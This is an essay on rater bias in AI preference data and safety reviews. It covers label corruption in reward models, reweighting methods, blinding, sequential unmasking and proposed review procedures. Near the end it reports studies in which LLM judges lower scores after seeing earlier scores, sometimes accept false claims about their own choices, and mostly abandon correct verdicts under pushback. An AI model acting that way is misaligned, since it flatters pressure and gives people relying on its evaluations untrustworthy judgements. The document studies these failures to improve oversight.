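Adding more raters averages out independent errors but not a bias they all share. If every rater leans towards B when A is correct, a small group will sometimes pick A by luck, but a large group almost never will, so hiring more raters makes the company more certain of the wrong answer.

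Companies often collect only one label per pair, but the same reasoning applies, because a reward model learns from what many pairs have in common. A thousand raters who each label a different pair can still teach it to favour bullet points like B's.

Statisticians usually warn about a different problem with raters who work together, which is that their answers are correlated and so contain less information than they seem to. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate it with a standard formula. If raters work in groups of n and the correlation within a group is ρ, the effective number of raters is the real number divided by

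1 + (n − 1) × ρ

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference annotators, so the figures are only illustrative.

Correlation between raters' errors makes their average rating less precise but doesn't shift it, and a company can compensate by recruiting from more groups. A shared lean shifts the average, even if the raters have never met and their remaining errors are independent. Recruiting from more groups helps with a lean only if the new groups don't share it.

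### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu followed up the experiment on swapped choices by corrupting the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 preference pairs to see how real reward models respond. In some versions, Wu reversed the preference labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

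One measure was signal strength, the gap between the average reward for preferred responses and the average for rejected ones. According to a curve fitted to the results, this gap halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The other measure was accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response got the higher reward. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

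The two measures can differ this much because accuracy depends only on which reward is higher. In the example above, random errors cut the gap from 0.40 to 0.24, but A still has the higher reward. For the same reason, a weaker signal may do less harm than it seems. If all the gaps shrink by half, a developer can halve the penalty λ and get the same chatbot. The serious damage comes from changes in which responses score highest.

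With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but the model changed its preferred response in 11% of test pairs. It must therefore have gone from right to wrong in about 6% of pairs and from wrong to right in about 5%. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, because retraining on identical data with a different random starting point also changes some of a model's preferences.

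Random label errors also made the smaller model rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. So even errors that favour neither response can bias a reward model, if it relies on a surface feature when the labels are uninformative.

Which labels were wrong also made a large difference. Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in some versions and the 30% with the largest gaps in others. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping the clear ones left it largely intact. The smaller model changed its preference in 40% of test pairs after the close pairs were swapped and in 23% after the clear ones were.

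If this is right, commitments could do more harm than random errors at the same rate, because they change votes mostly on close pairs. A commitment of 0.6 changes about 15% of votes when the gap is 0.4 but less than 4% when the gap is 3.

The result is surprising, though. In the Bradley-Terry model, swapping a pair that raters would split 55 to 45 should change little, because the label was already almost a coin toss. Swapping a pair they would split 95 to 5 should do much more damage. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) argue in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that clear pairs determine which features a model rewards, while close pairs determine how large its reward gaps are. That could explain the weaker signal, but not the changed preferences in 40% of test pairs. How one identifies the close pairs also matters, since the size of a gap is itself an estimate. Someone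 should repeat this part of the experiment before developers rely on it.

### Picking the best of 64

Wu also tested whether the corrupted reward models would choose worse responses. For each of 200 prompts, a chatbot wrote 64 responses, and each reward model picked the response it scored highest from the first one, two, four and so on up to all 64. An uncorrupted reward model then scored the chosen responses. When the uncorrupted model made the choice, having more responses to choose from raised the score by 0.335. This gain shrank as corruption increased and was about zero at 50% corruption.

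The result at 50% was inevitable, since labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. The uncorrupted picks also had an advantage, because the judge had learned from the same labels as the model that made those picks. The gradual decline in the gain is more useful, because it shows that wrong labels affect choices as well as rewards on a test set.

Every corrupted model gave its own picks higher rewards as the number of responses to choose from grew, even the one trained on 50% wrong labels. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation. The rewards rise partly because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two, even if the numbers are random. So a developer can't tell from a rising reward that the responses are improving.

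### How far the experiment applies

These swaps were artificial, and Wu didn't measure any rater's prior commitment. An estimated 10% to 15% of the dataset's labels were already noisy before the swaps, so the total error rates were higher than the swap rates.

Both models were small. Wu notes that companies typically use reward models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The larger of the two tolerated twice as many errors, but it also had a different design, so size may not be the reason.

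*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found similar robustness to random errors in another setting. A reward model scored 0.804 on a benchmark when a quarter of its training labels were random and 0.722 when three quarters were. Systematic errors in how raters calibrated their ratings did almost no harm. This doesn't show that prior commitments are harmless, because a calibration error, such as calling slight preferences strong, needn't favour either response.

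Shared commitments would also be harder to notice than Wu's swaps. Wu tested the models on original labels, but a company usually tests a reward model on labels from the same raters who supplied the training data. If all of those raters favour B, a reward model that has learned to favour B will predict their choices better, so its test accuracy could rise even as its judgements get worse.

### Giving doubtful labels less weight

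Several methods try to find wrong labels and reduce their influence. Many build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same Bradley-Terry formula but trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Luo and colleagues' method gives each label a weight between 0 and 1. At 1 the label counts in full, at ½ it has no effect, and at 0 it counts as a vote for the other response. Every weight starts at 1. The method trains the model, lowers the weights of labels that strongly contradict what the model has learned, and repeats.

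Luo and colleagues tested this on about 20,000 comparisons with 10%, 20% or 30% of labels reversed at random. An automated judge compared each resulting chatbot with one trained by ordinary DPO on unreversed labels, where 50% would be a tie:

| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | With adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% |

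The weights worked well against random errors, though apparently without identifying most of them. The method lowered the weights of only 30% to 31% of reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others. It also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been reversed, so part of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps discounting doubtful labels already in the dataset.

There is a limit to how well anyone can identify a wrong label from a single vote. Luo and colleagues show that if reversed and correct labels are equally common, even someone who knows the true gap will misclassify a label with probability

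1 / (1 + e^|gap|)

For a gap of 0.4, that is 40%, hardly better than guessing, and for a gap of 3 it is about 5%. So these methods are weakest on close pairs, where prior commitments change the most votes. The share of wrong labels also matters. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) found that learned weights clearly distinguished reversed labels from correct ones when 20% or 30% of labels were wrong, but less well at 40%.

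Shared commitments cause a worse problem, because the method identifies doubtful labels by comparing them with a model trained on the same labels. If all the raters lean towards B, the model learns to score B higher, and votes for A look like mistakes. The method may then discount the labels that were right.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that labelling errors linked to a feature of the responses can pull the first round of training towards that feature, and that their method then stays near the wrong answer. They simulated errors linked to an irrelevant feature and measured how far the learned preference pointed in the wrong direction. Ordinary training scored 0.59, their method 0.57, and training on correct labels 0.15.

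Xu and colleagues instead use features of each pair, such as the length of the responses and the difference in length, to estimate how likely its label is to be wrong. These features stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so they can show that a pair is hard to judge, but not that raters favour one of the responses.

### Estimating each rater's lean

Ferrara and colleagues model each rater's bias directly. The developer names a feature that shouldn't influence the ratings, and their method, BA-DPO, estimates how strongly each rater favours it. Training then gives less weight to votes for a response with the feature, because bias may partly explain them, and more weight to votes against one.

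To test this, they created 60 artificial raters with known biases. Each response ended in a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and most of the artificial raters favoured certain names. A chatbot that had signed with women's names half the time did so 96% of the time after ordinary DPO and about 55% of the time after BA-DPO. Across both kinds of name and two sizes of chatbot, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift.

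One method gives more weight to groups of raters whose labels the chatbot fits badly. It removed only 4% to 8% of the shift towards women's names, because all the groups favoured those names and there was no disagreement for the method to correct.

In a dataset with 227 real annotators, Ferrara and colleagues named answer length as the unwanted feature. Ordinary DPO made the smaller chatbot's answers 96 tokens (word fragments) longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. It is hard to judge whether that was the right amount, because longer answers are sometimes better.

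BA-DPO corrects only for features that the developer names and a program can detect. A company that suspects raters of favouring model B could name "written by B" as the feature, if it had recorded which model wrote each response. Pairs in which B wrote both responses would be unaffected, because the raters' bias towards B cancels out, and the reward model could still learn about quality from them. But the company couldn't use the corrected labels to find out whether B is better than A, because the method might treat B's real advantage as bias.

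### A shared commitment looks exactly like quality

This problem would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose raters choose A 45% of the time. Each of these explanations predicts exactly that:

| Explanation | A's true advantage | Every rater's commitment to B | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better, but raters favour B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 45% |
| B is better, and raters are fair | −0.2 | 0 | 45% |
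| A is much better, and raters strongly favour B | 1.0 | 1.2 | 45% |

Ferrara and colleagues prove that if you add any amount to the reward for a feature and subtract the same amount from every rater's bias towards it, the probability of every vote stays the same.

The labels do show how raters differ. If Nadia's votes imply a gap of −0.2 and her colleague's imply 0.4, she leans towards B by 0.6 more than he does. That could be because she is biased towards B, he is biased towards A, or both. In the experiment with signatures, BA-DPO's estimates of individual biases correlated with the true ones at 0.95 or higher. This is little evidence that it estimated the average bias correctly, because adding the same amount to every estimate wouldn't change the correlation.

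BA-DPO could still remove most of the shared bias in that experiment because training kept the chatbot close to its original rate of using the feature. This assumes that the original rate was right, which was a good assumption for signatures because the chatbot started out balanced and names had nothing to do with quality. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of a starting point normative, meaning that the developer has to make it and can't infer it from the labels. If the question is which of two models is better, assuming that neither deserves an advantage presupposes an answer.

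A set of labels for which someone knows the commitment would settle it. Suppose the raters lean towards B only because they see its name. If the company hides the names from some raters, those raters' votes will imply a gap of 0.4, while the others' votes will imply −0.2, so the commitment is the difference, 0.6.

Assigning the names at random would work too. When B's name is on B's response, raters choose A 45% of the time, a gap of −0.2. When B's name is on A's response, the commitment helps A, and raters choose A 73% of the time, a gap of 1.0. The average of the two gaps, 0.4, is A's true advantage, and half their difference, 0.6, is the effect of the commitment. Both calculations assume that raters don't recognise the models from their writing. Neither would reveal a commitment that raters formed from the text, such as a liking for one response's opening lines.

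The company wouldn't need to blind every label. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu et al., 2026) studies how to combine a few trusted human labels with many cheap but biased ones from an AI. The basic approach is to collect both kinds of label for some items, measure how they differ, and use that difference to correct the rest of the cheap labels. The paper shows that when such a correction removes all the bias, its precision depends on the number of trusted labels, and adding more cheap ones eventually stops helping.

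For a pair like A and B, 100 blinded labels would give the true gap to within about 0.4 either way, and about 1,600 would give it to within 0.1. Adding a million unblinded labels wouldn't reduce the number of blinded labels needed.

Frankel and colleagues' own method accepts a little bias in exchange for more precision. In its simplest form, the best weight for the trusted estimate is

B² / (B² + V)

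B is the bias of the unblinded labels, and V is the variance of the trusted estimate, which is about 0.04 for 100 blinded labels. If the shared commitment is 0.6, the blinded labels should get 90% of the weight. If it is only 0.1, they should get about 19%, and the company does better by relying mostly on its unblinded labels. But it needs some blinded labels to find out which case it is in.

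## Which changes to rating and review procedures help?

A company that blinds some of its raters can measure the bias in the others' ratings, but preventing that bias would be better. Most proposed remedies change what a rater sees first and what she writes down first. If she records her own judgement before she sees an AI's answer or a colleague's, she is less likely to repeat their mistakes, but she may also be less willing to listen when they are right.

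### Who should judge first?

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI made them more accurate overall, but they also followed it from a correct answer to a wrong one at a rate of about 7%.

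Researchers often measure how much advice moves people like this:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert settles on 48%, she has moved 8 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, which is a weight of 0.4. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. In a related statistical model, the pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, and they gave it more when they were short of time.

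Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but it needn't be a mistake. If an expert and an AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the expert should average their estimates. Relying more on the AI under time pressure can also make sense, because hurried estimates are worse. But time pressure also made the experts' errors after bad advice larger. Some of the 7% would presumably have happened without the AI, because people's estimates vary over time. Every expert judged alone before seeing the AI's estimate, so the study can't show whether doing so protected them, and the two-week gap was long enough for them to forget most of their first answers.

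In an experiment by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people chose the missing panel in visual puzzles and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. While their answers were still fresh, they saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Each extra point of confidence went with 42% lower odds of switching to an AI answer that conflicted with their own (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.75). So if people with a confidence of 2 switched 60% of the time, those with a confidence of 3 would switch about 47% of the time, and those with a confidence of 5 about 23%.

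Confident people should switch less often if they are more often right, so the ratio alone doesn't show loyalty. The accuracy figures suggest it more strongly. People went from 37% to 50% correct after seeing the AI's answers, although they could see on the screen that the AI was right about 76% of the time. They would probably have done better by copying its answers.

In a second experiment by the same researchers, people saw the AI's answer from the start. The AI was right on 60% of the puzzles. People with its help scored between 54% and 61%, compared with 25% for people working alone, so they closed most or all of the gap between themselves and the AI. People in the first experiment, who answered before seeing the AI's answer, closed about a third of theirs. This difference is consistent with people becoming loyal to answers they have already given. But the two experiments used different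 puzzles and different AI accuracy, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to one order or the other. Seeing the AI's answer first also had a drawback, because when the AI was wrong, people found the right answer only 16% to 38% of the time, depending on what else they saw with its answer.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) randomised the order of two outside sources, but did not vary whether people formed their own view first. The 278 participants judged four products from Amazon, such as a camera and a dog lead. They read the product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some actual reviews, in random order. The AI summary had more influence when it came before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and only they could displace an impression people had already formed. People also underestimated how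 much the summaries had swayed them.

They rated the product at every stage, so they may have been anchored to either the first source or the rating they had just given. It is also reasonable to learn less from a summary after reading some reviews. Still, if Nadia has to see an AI's critique of two responses, this finding is a reason to let her read the responses first.

Evidence that stating an early verdict influences the final one is often weaker than it seems. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, cite an experiment in which students playing jurors gave a tentative verdict and later a final one. Those who first said "innocent" tended to acquit, and those who first said "guilty" were more likely to convict. This would happen even if stating the verdict had no effect, because someone who leans towards guilt halfway through will usually still lean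 that way at the end.

A company collecting labels can avoid much of the trade-off between independent and informed ratings by recording both. A rater compares a pair of responses, reads the AI's critique, and then rates the pair again. The first rating is independent of the AI, the second is better informed, and the difference shows how far the critique moved the rater. This requires an extra click and time to read the critique. If the company needs independent evidence, it should train on the first rating.

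A reviewer who must give a single final answer faces a trade-off between clinging to her first answer and trusting the AI too much. On everyday questions where the AI is usually right, asking for a first answer may reduce accuracy somewhat. But a safety reviewer must catch cases where the AI or the developer is wrong, so I would have her commit first and accept some stubbornness. Showing her arguments for both sides, as in Recchia's first study, may reduce undue trust in the AI, and voting among several reviewers helps if they don't share a mistaken belief.

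Showing an explanation with the AI's answer can also help on some tasks. On verbal logic questions, people who saw a language model's explanation scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer and 60% for the model itself. In the first puzzle experiment, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate, probably because an account of a visual pattern is harder to check than a verbal argument. A critique is more useful if it points to something the rater can verify, such as the line of code that fails.

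### Evidence first, context later

In 2008, a group of forensic scientists proposed a "judge first" procedure called sequential unmasking, in which an analyst interprets the DNA from a crime scene before seeing the suspect's profile. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) propose a stricter version, linear sequential unmasking, in *Context Management Toolbox*.

Suppose Nadia has to decide whether a model's reply to a chemistry question is dangerous. A colleague who acts as case manager removes whatever she doesn't need, such as the model's name and the red-teamer's opinion that the attack worked. Nadia reads the prompt and the reply, then records her verdict and how confident she is. The case manager waits until she has done this before showing her relevant information that might sway her, such as an expert's reference answer. She may then revise her verdict, and the log keeps both versions with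 the reason for the change.

The 2008 version let analysts make any changes as long as they documented them. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes bias visible without preventing it. They suggest limiting the number of changes, or letting examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it. They also suggest basing the rules for changes on the examiner's recorded confidence. Nadia can revise freely if she was unsure, but if she was certain, a second examiner who hasn't seen the context should review the change, or the rules could forbid it.

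This rule deliberately makes people more likely to keep their first judgement. It is based on the assumption that the context is more likely to mislead an examiner than to expose a mistake. That is reasonable for a suspect's fingerprint but not for an expert's answer to a chemistry question. An outright ban on changing confident verdicts would therefore be bad for AI rating. Sending such changes to a second rater would be safer.

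Someone also has to decide the order in which to present information. An expanded version of the method ranks each piece by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. CSAFE (2025), an American centre for forensic statistics, describes a worksheet on which users score information from 1 to 5 on each criterion and note how they will limit any harm. Experts don't always agree on the best order. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of abuse. Nineteen would read the transcript of the child's interview, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would watch the recording first and then read the transcript. Some valued the recording as the original evidence, while others worried that the child's visible emotions would bias them.

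The most direct test of sequencing had discouraging results. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) gave 308 people, most with no experience of risk assessment, an invented case of a man imprisoned for rape. The participants filled in a short risk scale based on his age and criminal record, learned that the correct result was a below-average risk of reoffending, and said whether their own assessment would be higher, lower or the same. Some also read details that the scale doesn't use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim.

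| When people read the irrelevant details | Departed from the scale's result |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| After filling in the scale | 72% |
| Before filling in the scale | 76% |

Nearly all the departures were upwards. The data were about 7.5 times as likely if sequencing made no difference as if it reduced the bias. Among people who filled in the scale correctly, the ratio fell to 2.75, which is weak evidence either way.

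I don't think this refutes the method. Sequencing should protect the step people complete before they see the context. Here that step was filling in the scale, but everyone then learned the correct result, which removed any distortion from it. Both groups made their final assessment after seeing the details. The experiment therefore shows that a delay doesn't protect a judgement people haven't made yet, but not whether a judgement they had already recorded would have been less biased.

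A related objection from the method's defenders is that the expanded method tells people to leave irrelevant information out, not to show it later. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) reply that psychologists who assess offenders get little guidance on what to consider, and so often use irrelevant information. They had also pointed out in their original paper that the job requires analysing everything in the file. They agree that nobody has tested the complete procedure, including the log of changes, in their field, and that future studies should use experts. In *A Digital Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded Toolkit for Information Management In Forensic Psychology*, Stephens and Neal (2026) plan to give a digital version to about 600 licensed evaluators. They will examine how evaluators prioritise information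 and whether they find the toolkit usable, so the study won't show whether it reduces bias.

Researchers also disagree about whether forensic scientists need the method at all. Langenburg and colleagues (2014) played down the size of the problem. *Do observer effects matter* replies that their way of scoring cases seems subjective and that their classification leaves out the most important factors, which are what the analyst expects and wants and how ambiguous the evidence is.

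Unlike the psychologists, AI companies can usually delete a model's name or a colleague's score from the file, and they should do so when the information is irrelevant. When raters need the information, companies should show it only after the rater has recorded an initial judgement, and they should keep that judgement.

### Choosing the criteria before the winner

Suppose A's programs have helpful comments and B's are short. If Nadia likes A, she can decide that comments matter more than brevity, and she may believe she has always thought so.

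In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked participants to evaluate candidates for police chief, some streetwise and others well educated. Participants tended to consider a quality more important for the job when a male candidate had it. This bias in favour of men disappeared when participants committed to the importance of each quality before learning the candidate's sex.

The best experimental evidence for having raters commit to criteria in advance comes from a hiring experiment. Repeating it would test the remedy only if the new participants still favoured men to begin with, because otherwise there would be no bias to remove. Wu recommends that preference annotators set explicit criteria before they commit to a choice, but didn't test the idea.

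Criteria also leave raters some freedom. Nadia can no longer change how much comments count, but she can still be generous about whether A's comments are helpful. If she knows both models, she can choose criteria that suit A from the start, so somebody who hasn't seen the responses should write the criteria. A fixed list will sometimes omit a serious fault that nobody foresaw, so raters need a box for reporting one. The company can then revise the list and apply the new version to every response, not just the one that prompted the report.

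### Imagining the opposite result

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, repeated the 1979 death penalty experiment with new instructions. Asking some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible didn't help. They corrected the bias in others by telling them to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

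The difference makes sense if people don't know that they are biased. Someone who believes she is being fair sees nothing to change when told to be fair, but she can answer a specific question. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, also argues that willpower doesn't remedy bias and that trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it. He recommends that investigators consider several hypotheses, as doctors do in a differential diagnosis. He cites research in which investigators with more than one hypothesis reached different, though not necessarily better, conclusions.

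Nadia might be asked, "If this bug had been in A's program, would you have taken off as many points?" This is nearly the same as the test for bias based on Bayes' rule. At 30 seconds a pair, asking it for 10,000 comparisons would add 83 hours, and she would soon click "yes" without thinking. The students in the 1984 experiment had strong opinions and only a few things to read, so their situation was more like a safety review than like an annotator's two-hundredth pair. I would use the question for a few important decisions.

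### Can a model replace the rater?

A person can't forget the previous item or a score she has just seen. An AI judge seems able to avoid their influence, but only if the company using it starts a new session for every judgement and leaves the score out. Many systems instead pass a history of earlier scores from one step to the next.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured how being told about an earlier attempt and its score affects a model's rating. Eight models each scored 20 fixed texts many times on a scale from 0 to 5. Sometimes the prompt also said that the text was a revision and gave a score for the earlier attempt. The researchers chose that score at random from values below the pass mark of 4.

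The history lowered the average score for seven of the eight models. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for one of the Llama models. The share of texts that Claude passed fell by 22 percentage points.

This may not be anchoring in the usual sense. An anchored judge adjusts too little from the earlier score, so it should give lower scores after a 1 than after a 3.9. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's score fell by about the same amount whatever the earlier score was. On a summarisation task, its score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. A history of failure may lower the score by itself, with the earlier score having a further effect on some tasks.

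The models may have responded reasonably, since they weren't told that the scores were random, and a real low score for an earlier draft is some evidence about the revision. But a company that treats the new score as an independent opinion will count the old one twice, as happened with Nadia's prior in the ten pooled ratings.

Warnings were unreliable. On the summarisation task, when the model was told to ignore the history, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered, but the average drop was 0.46 instead of 0.43. Making the model reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63. The warning worked better on real business messages that GPT-4.1 had to sort into three categories. A wrong earlier label in the prompt reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning, accuracy was 74% with or without the label. On messages that an older system had mislabelled, including the old label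 cut the share that GPT-4.1 corrected from 22% to 11%. The simplest remedy is to leave out the old label, which Kapetanovic and colleagues consider the most direct safeguard.

Wu tested fifteen models for choice blindness. After each model chose between two responses and explained its choice, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The 50 human annotators had missed 91% of swaps, but the comparison is unfair to them because they saw only the substituted response, while the models still had access to both responses and their own explanation.

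When Wu had the models give only their choice, without an explanation, four of the fifteen accepted the false record significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Six models still caught nearly all the false records, so some models can apparently work out their choice again by rereading the responses. Pressure was a bigger problem, because the typical model gave way 91% of the time when Wu correctly stated its choice but pushed it to change its answer. An AI judge may therefore be less likely than a person to stick to its verdicts, but that is no advantage if it abandons a correct verdict because someone objects.

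*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that an AI judge's scores also shift with small details of the prompt: the order of the scoring rules, the labels for the scores, and the score attached to a reference answer. In Sun's experiments, expectations affected AI judges too. Running more copies of one model doesn't help, because they all share any bias it has.

AI judges are useful as a cheap second opinion, as long as each judgement starts in a fresh session without names or earlier scores. They can't replace blinded human labels, which a company still needs to check the AI judges. Stronger models than those tested are now available, so a company should repeat the tests on the model it plans to use.

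### A procedure for preference data

In both procedures below, a step is "tested" if an experiment in some field has compared people with and without it, and "inferred" if it follows from other findings or from arithmetic. No step has been fully tested on people who rate AI.

| Step | Tested or inferred | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who hasn't seen the responses writes the criteria | Tested in hiring | A few hours, and the list may omit something |
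| Hide the models' names | Tested in medicine | Very little, but raters may recognise a model's style |
| Randomise the order of pairs and which response is on the left | Inferred | Almost nothing |
| Record a rating before showing any AI critique or colleague's rating, and log revisions separately | Inferred from partial tests | A second rating for each pair |
| Repeat some pairs without telling the raters | Inferred | About 5% more ratings |
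| Have different people predict the winner and score the responses | Inferred | Extra staff |

I would start by hiding the model names from raters, because blinding has the strongest evidence and takes the least effort. Randomising the order of responses stops order effects from consistently favouring one model, though it doesn't make any single rating fairer.

Repeating comparisons can measure a problem but not fix it. A company that collects 20,000 comparisons and repeats 1,000 of them a few days later, with the sides swapped, would know its raters' consistency to within about three percentage points. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used 75 repeats, which left a margin of about 11 points. The company could learn more by showing the names on a random half of the repeats. If ratings move towards A only when its name is visible, expectation is the likely cause. These repeats should come at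 the end of a rater's work, because she can't forget the names once she has seen them.

The last step matters if the company wants forecasts as well as ratings, for example to decide which of two versions to develop. Dror gives a similar rule for crime laboratories, where the person who collected fingerprints at the scene should not be the one who compares them. Small teams will find this hard, but if the same people have to do both jobs, they can at least rate first and then predict how the remaining pairs will turn out.

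### A procedure for safety reviews

A safety review involves fewer judgements, and each one matters more, so slower methods are affordable.

| Step | Tested or inferred | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the thresholds, the tests and the rule for stopping before results arrive | Inferred | Early thresholds may turn out to be wrong |
| Have other reviewers rescore a sample without the first scores or the model's name | Tested in medicine | About eight hours per 100 transcripts, at five minutes each |
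| Slip in transcripts with known faults | Inferred | Time to make them convincing |
| Have reviewers write down a verdict before they meet | Tested on students judging lines | A few minutes, and some loyalty to wrong verdicts |
| Name one person to argue against release | Inferred from debate experiments | Days or weeks of an expert's time, and some false alarms |
| Log changes of verdict, and send reversals of confident ones to a blinded reviewer | Inferred | Some delay |

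The thresholds should include a rule for close calls. In the dispute over whether Anthropic's models had doubled the speed of research, the estimate was just below 2 and either answer was defensible. Anthropic could have written in advance that the threshold counts as crossed if there is, for example, at least a 30% chance that the true figure is above it. The company should be able to change a threshold that turns out to be badly chosen, but it should record the date and reason where outside assessors can read them, so that they can easily spot a change made after the results came in.

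Rescoring works best if the sample mixes the new model's transcripts with those of an older one, so the reviewers can't guess what the company hopes to find. The reviewers should use the same written criteria as the first group. Otherwise, a difference in scores may show only that the two groups had different standards.

Planting known faults in transcripts shows how much reviewers miss. Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023), in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, describe how Houston's crime laboratory gives its examiners fake evidence with known answers, disguised as ordinary casework. The laboratory's director finds this difficult because real evidence is often decayed, sticky and hard to imitate. Transcripts are easier to fake. If reviewers catch only 12 of 20 planted faults, the company has a reason to doubt a report that finds no faults. However, planted faults can only represent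 kinds that someone has already thought of.

The challenger should be a named person, because when objecting is everyone's job, each person can easily leave it to the others. She should be able to order new tests, and her pay shouldn't depend on the release date. The evidence for appointing a challenger is thin. In Carro's experiment, people became more accurate after hearing two sides, but both debaters were AIs that argued as well as they could. A person who argues against release only because it is her turn may be less persuasive, and her colleagues may discount what she says, so it would be better to appoint someone who already has doubts.

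The person who makes the final decision should see everything, including the context that the reviewers didn't have and the log of changes they made. She should also answer in writing whether the evidence would have been judged the same way if the result had been the opposite. For example, if the developer dismisses a failed test as badly designed, she should consider whether it would have said so if the model had passed.

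### Testing whether a stated expectation matters

None of this settles whether asking raters for an expectation does harm. An experiment could find out fairly cheaply.

Every rater would compare responses from two named models, A and B. Before starting, half would read a true report of an earlier test that A won, and the other half would read a true report of a different test that B won. Within each half, a coin toss would assign each rater either to type which model they expect to win and how sure they are, or to spend the same time on a neutral question, such as how clear the instructions are. Everyone would then compare the same 20 pairs, with the correct model name above each response. The two responses in each pair should be close in quality, because expectations probably matter most when the choice is hard.

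The main measure is how often raters choose the model their report favoured. If the reports have no effect, this will average 50% however good the models are. For example, if raters would choose A in 60% of pairs without a report, those who read a report favouring A will still choose A in 60%, and those who read one favouring B will choose B in 40%, which averages 50%. If the reports sway raters, the average will rise both among those who typed an expectation and among those who didn't. Any further rise among those who typed one is the effect of stating it.

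Suppose the neutral group is at 50% and stating an expectation raises the figure to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d²

ratings, where p is the average of the two percentages (0.525) and d is the difference between them (0.05). That comes to about 1,570 if all the ratings are independent.

One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so they won't be independent. If they correlate at 0.05 and each person rates 20 pairs, the study needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many ratings as it would if they were independent. Each group then needs about 3,060 ratings from 153 raters. Having each person rate 100 pairs would reduce the number of raters only to about 93, while tripling the number of ratings. If the correlation were 0.2, each group would need about 377 raters giving 20 ratings each,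 so the researchers should measure the correlation in a pilot study first.

At four minutes a pair and $20 an hour, two groups of 153 raters would cost about $8,000 in wages. A smaller effect would cost more to detect. A bias as large as the 14% average exaggeration in the medical trials would move an even split only to about 54%, and detecting it would take about 270 raters per group. Stating an expectation might add even less bias.

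The reports also have to be convincing. The researchers can't know what the neutral group privately expects, so they must compare people by the report they read, not by what they typed. If 80% of raters expect what the report suggests and 20% expect the reverse, a true effect of five points will look like three, and the experiment will need nearly three times as many people.

A third group could write down its criteria instead of a prediction, which would be the first test of that remedy on people who rate AI responses. A fourth could judge the responses without seeing names. Each group would add about 153 people. Raters could also return a week later to judge the same pairs without names. If the groups still differed, that would mean stating an expectation had changed what people thought of the responses, not just which name they were willing to vote for.

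To distinguish selective weighting from anchoring, the researchers would need response pairs with a known flaw, sometimes in the favoured model's response and sometimes in the other. They could then see whether raters who stated an expectation penalise the flaw more in one than in the other. Detecting a five-point difference in that comparison takes about four times as many ratings.

If the experiment found no difference between the two main groups, the 95% interval would still extend about 3.5 points either way. That would be precise enough for many companies to keep asking raters for predictions. A developer comparing two nearly equal models would want a larger experiment, or would get predictions from people who aren't doing the rating.
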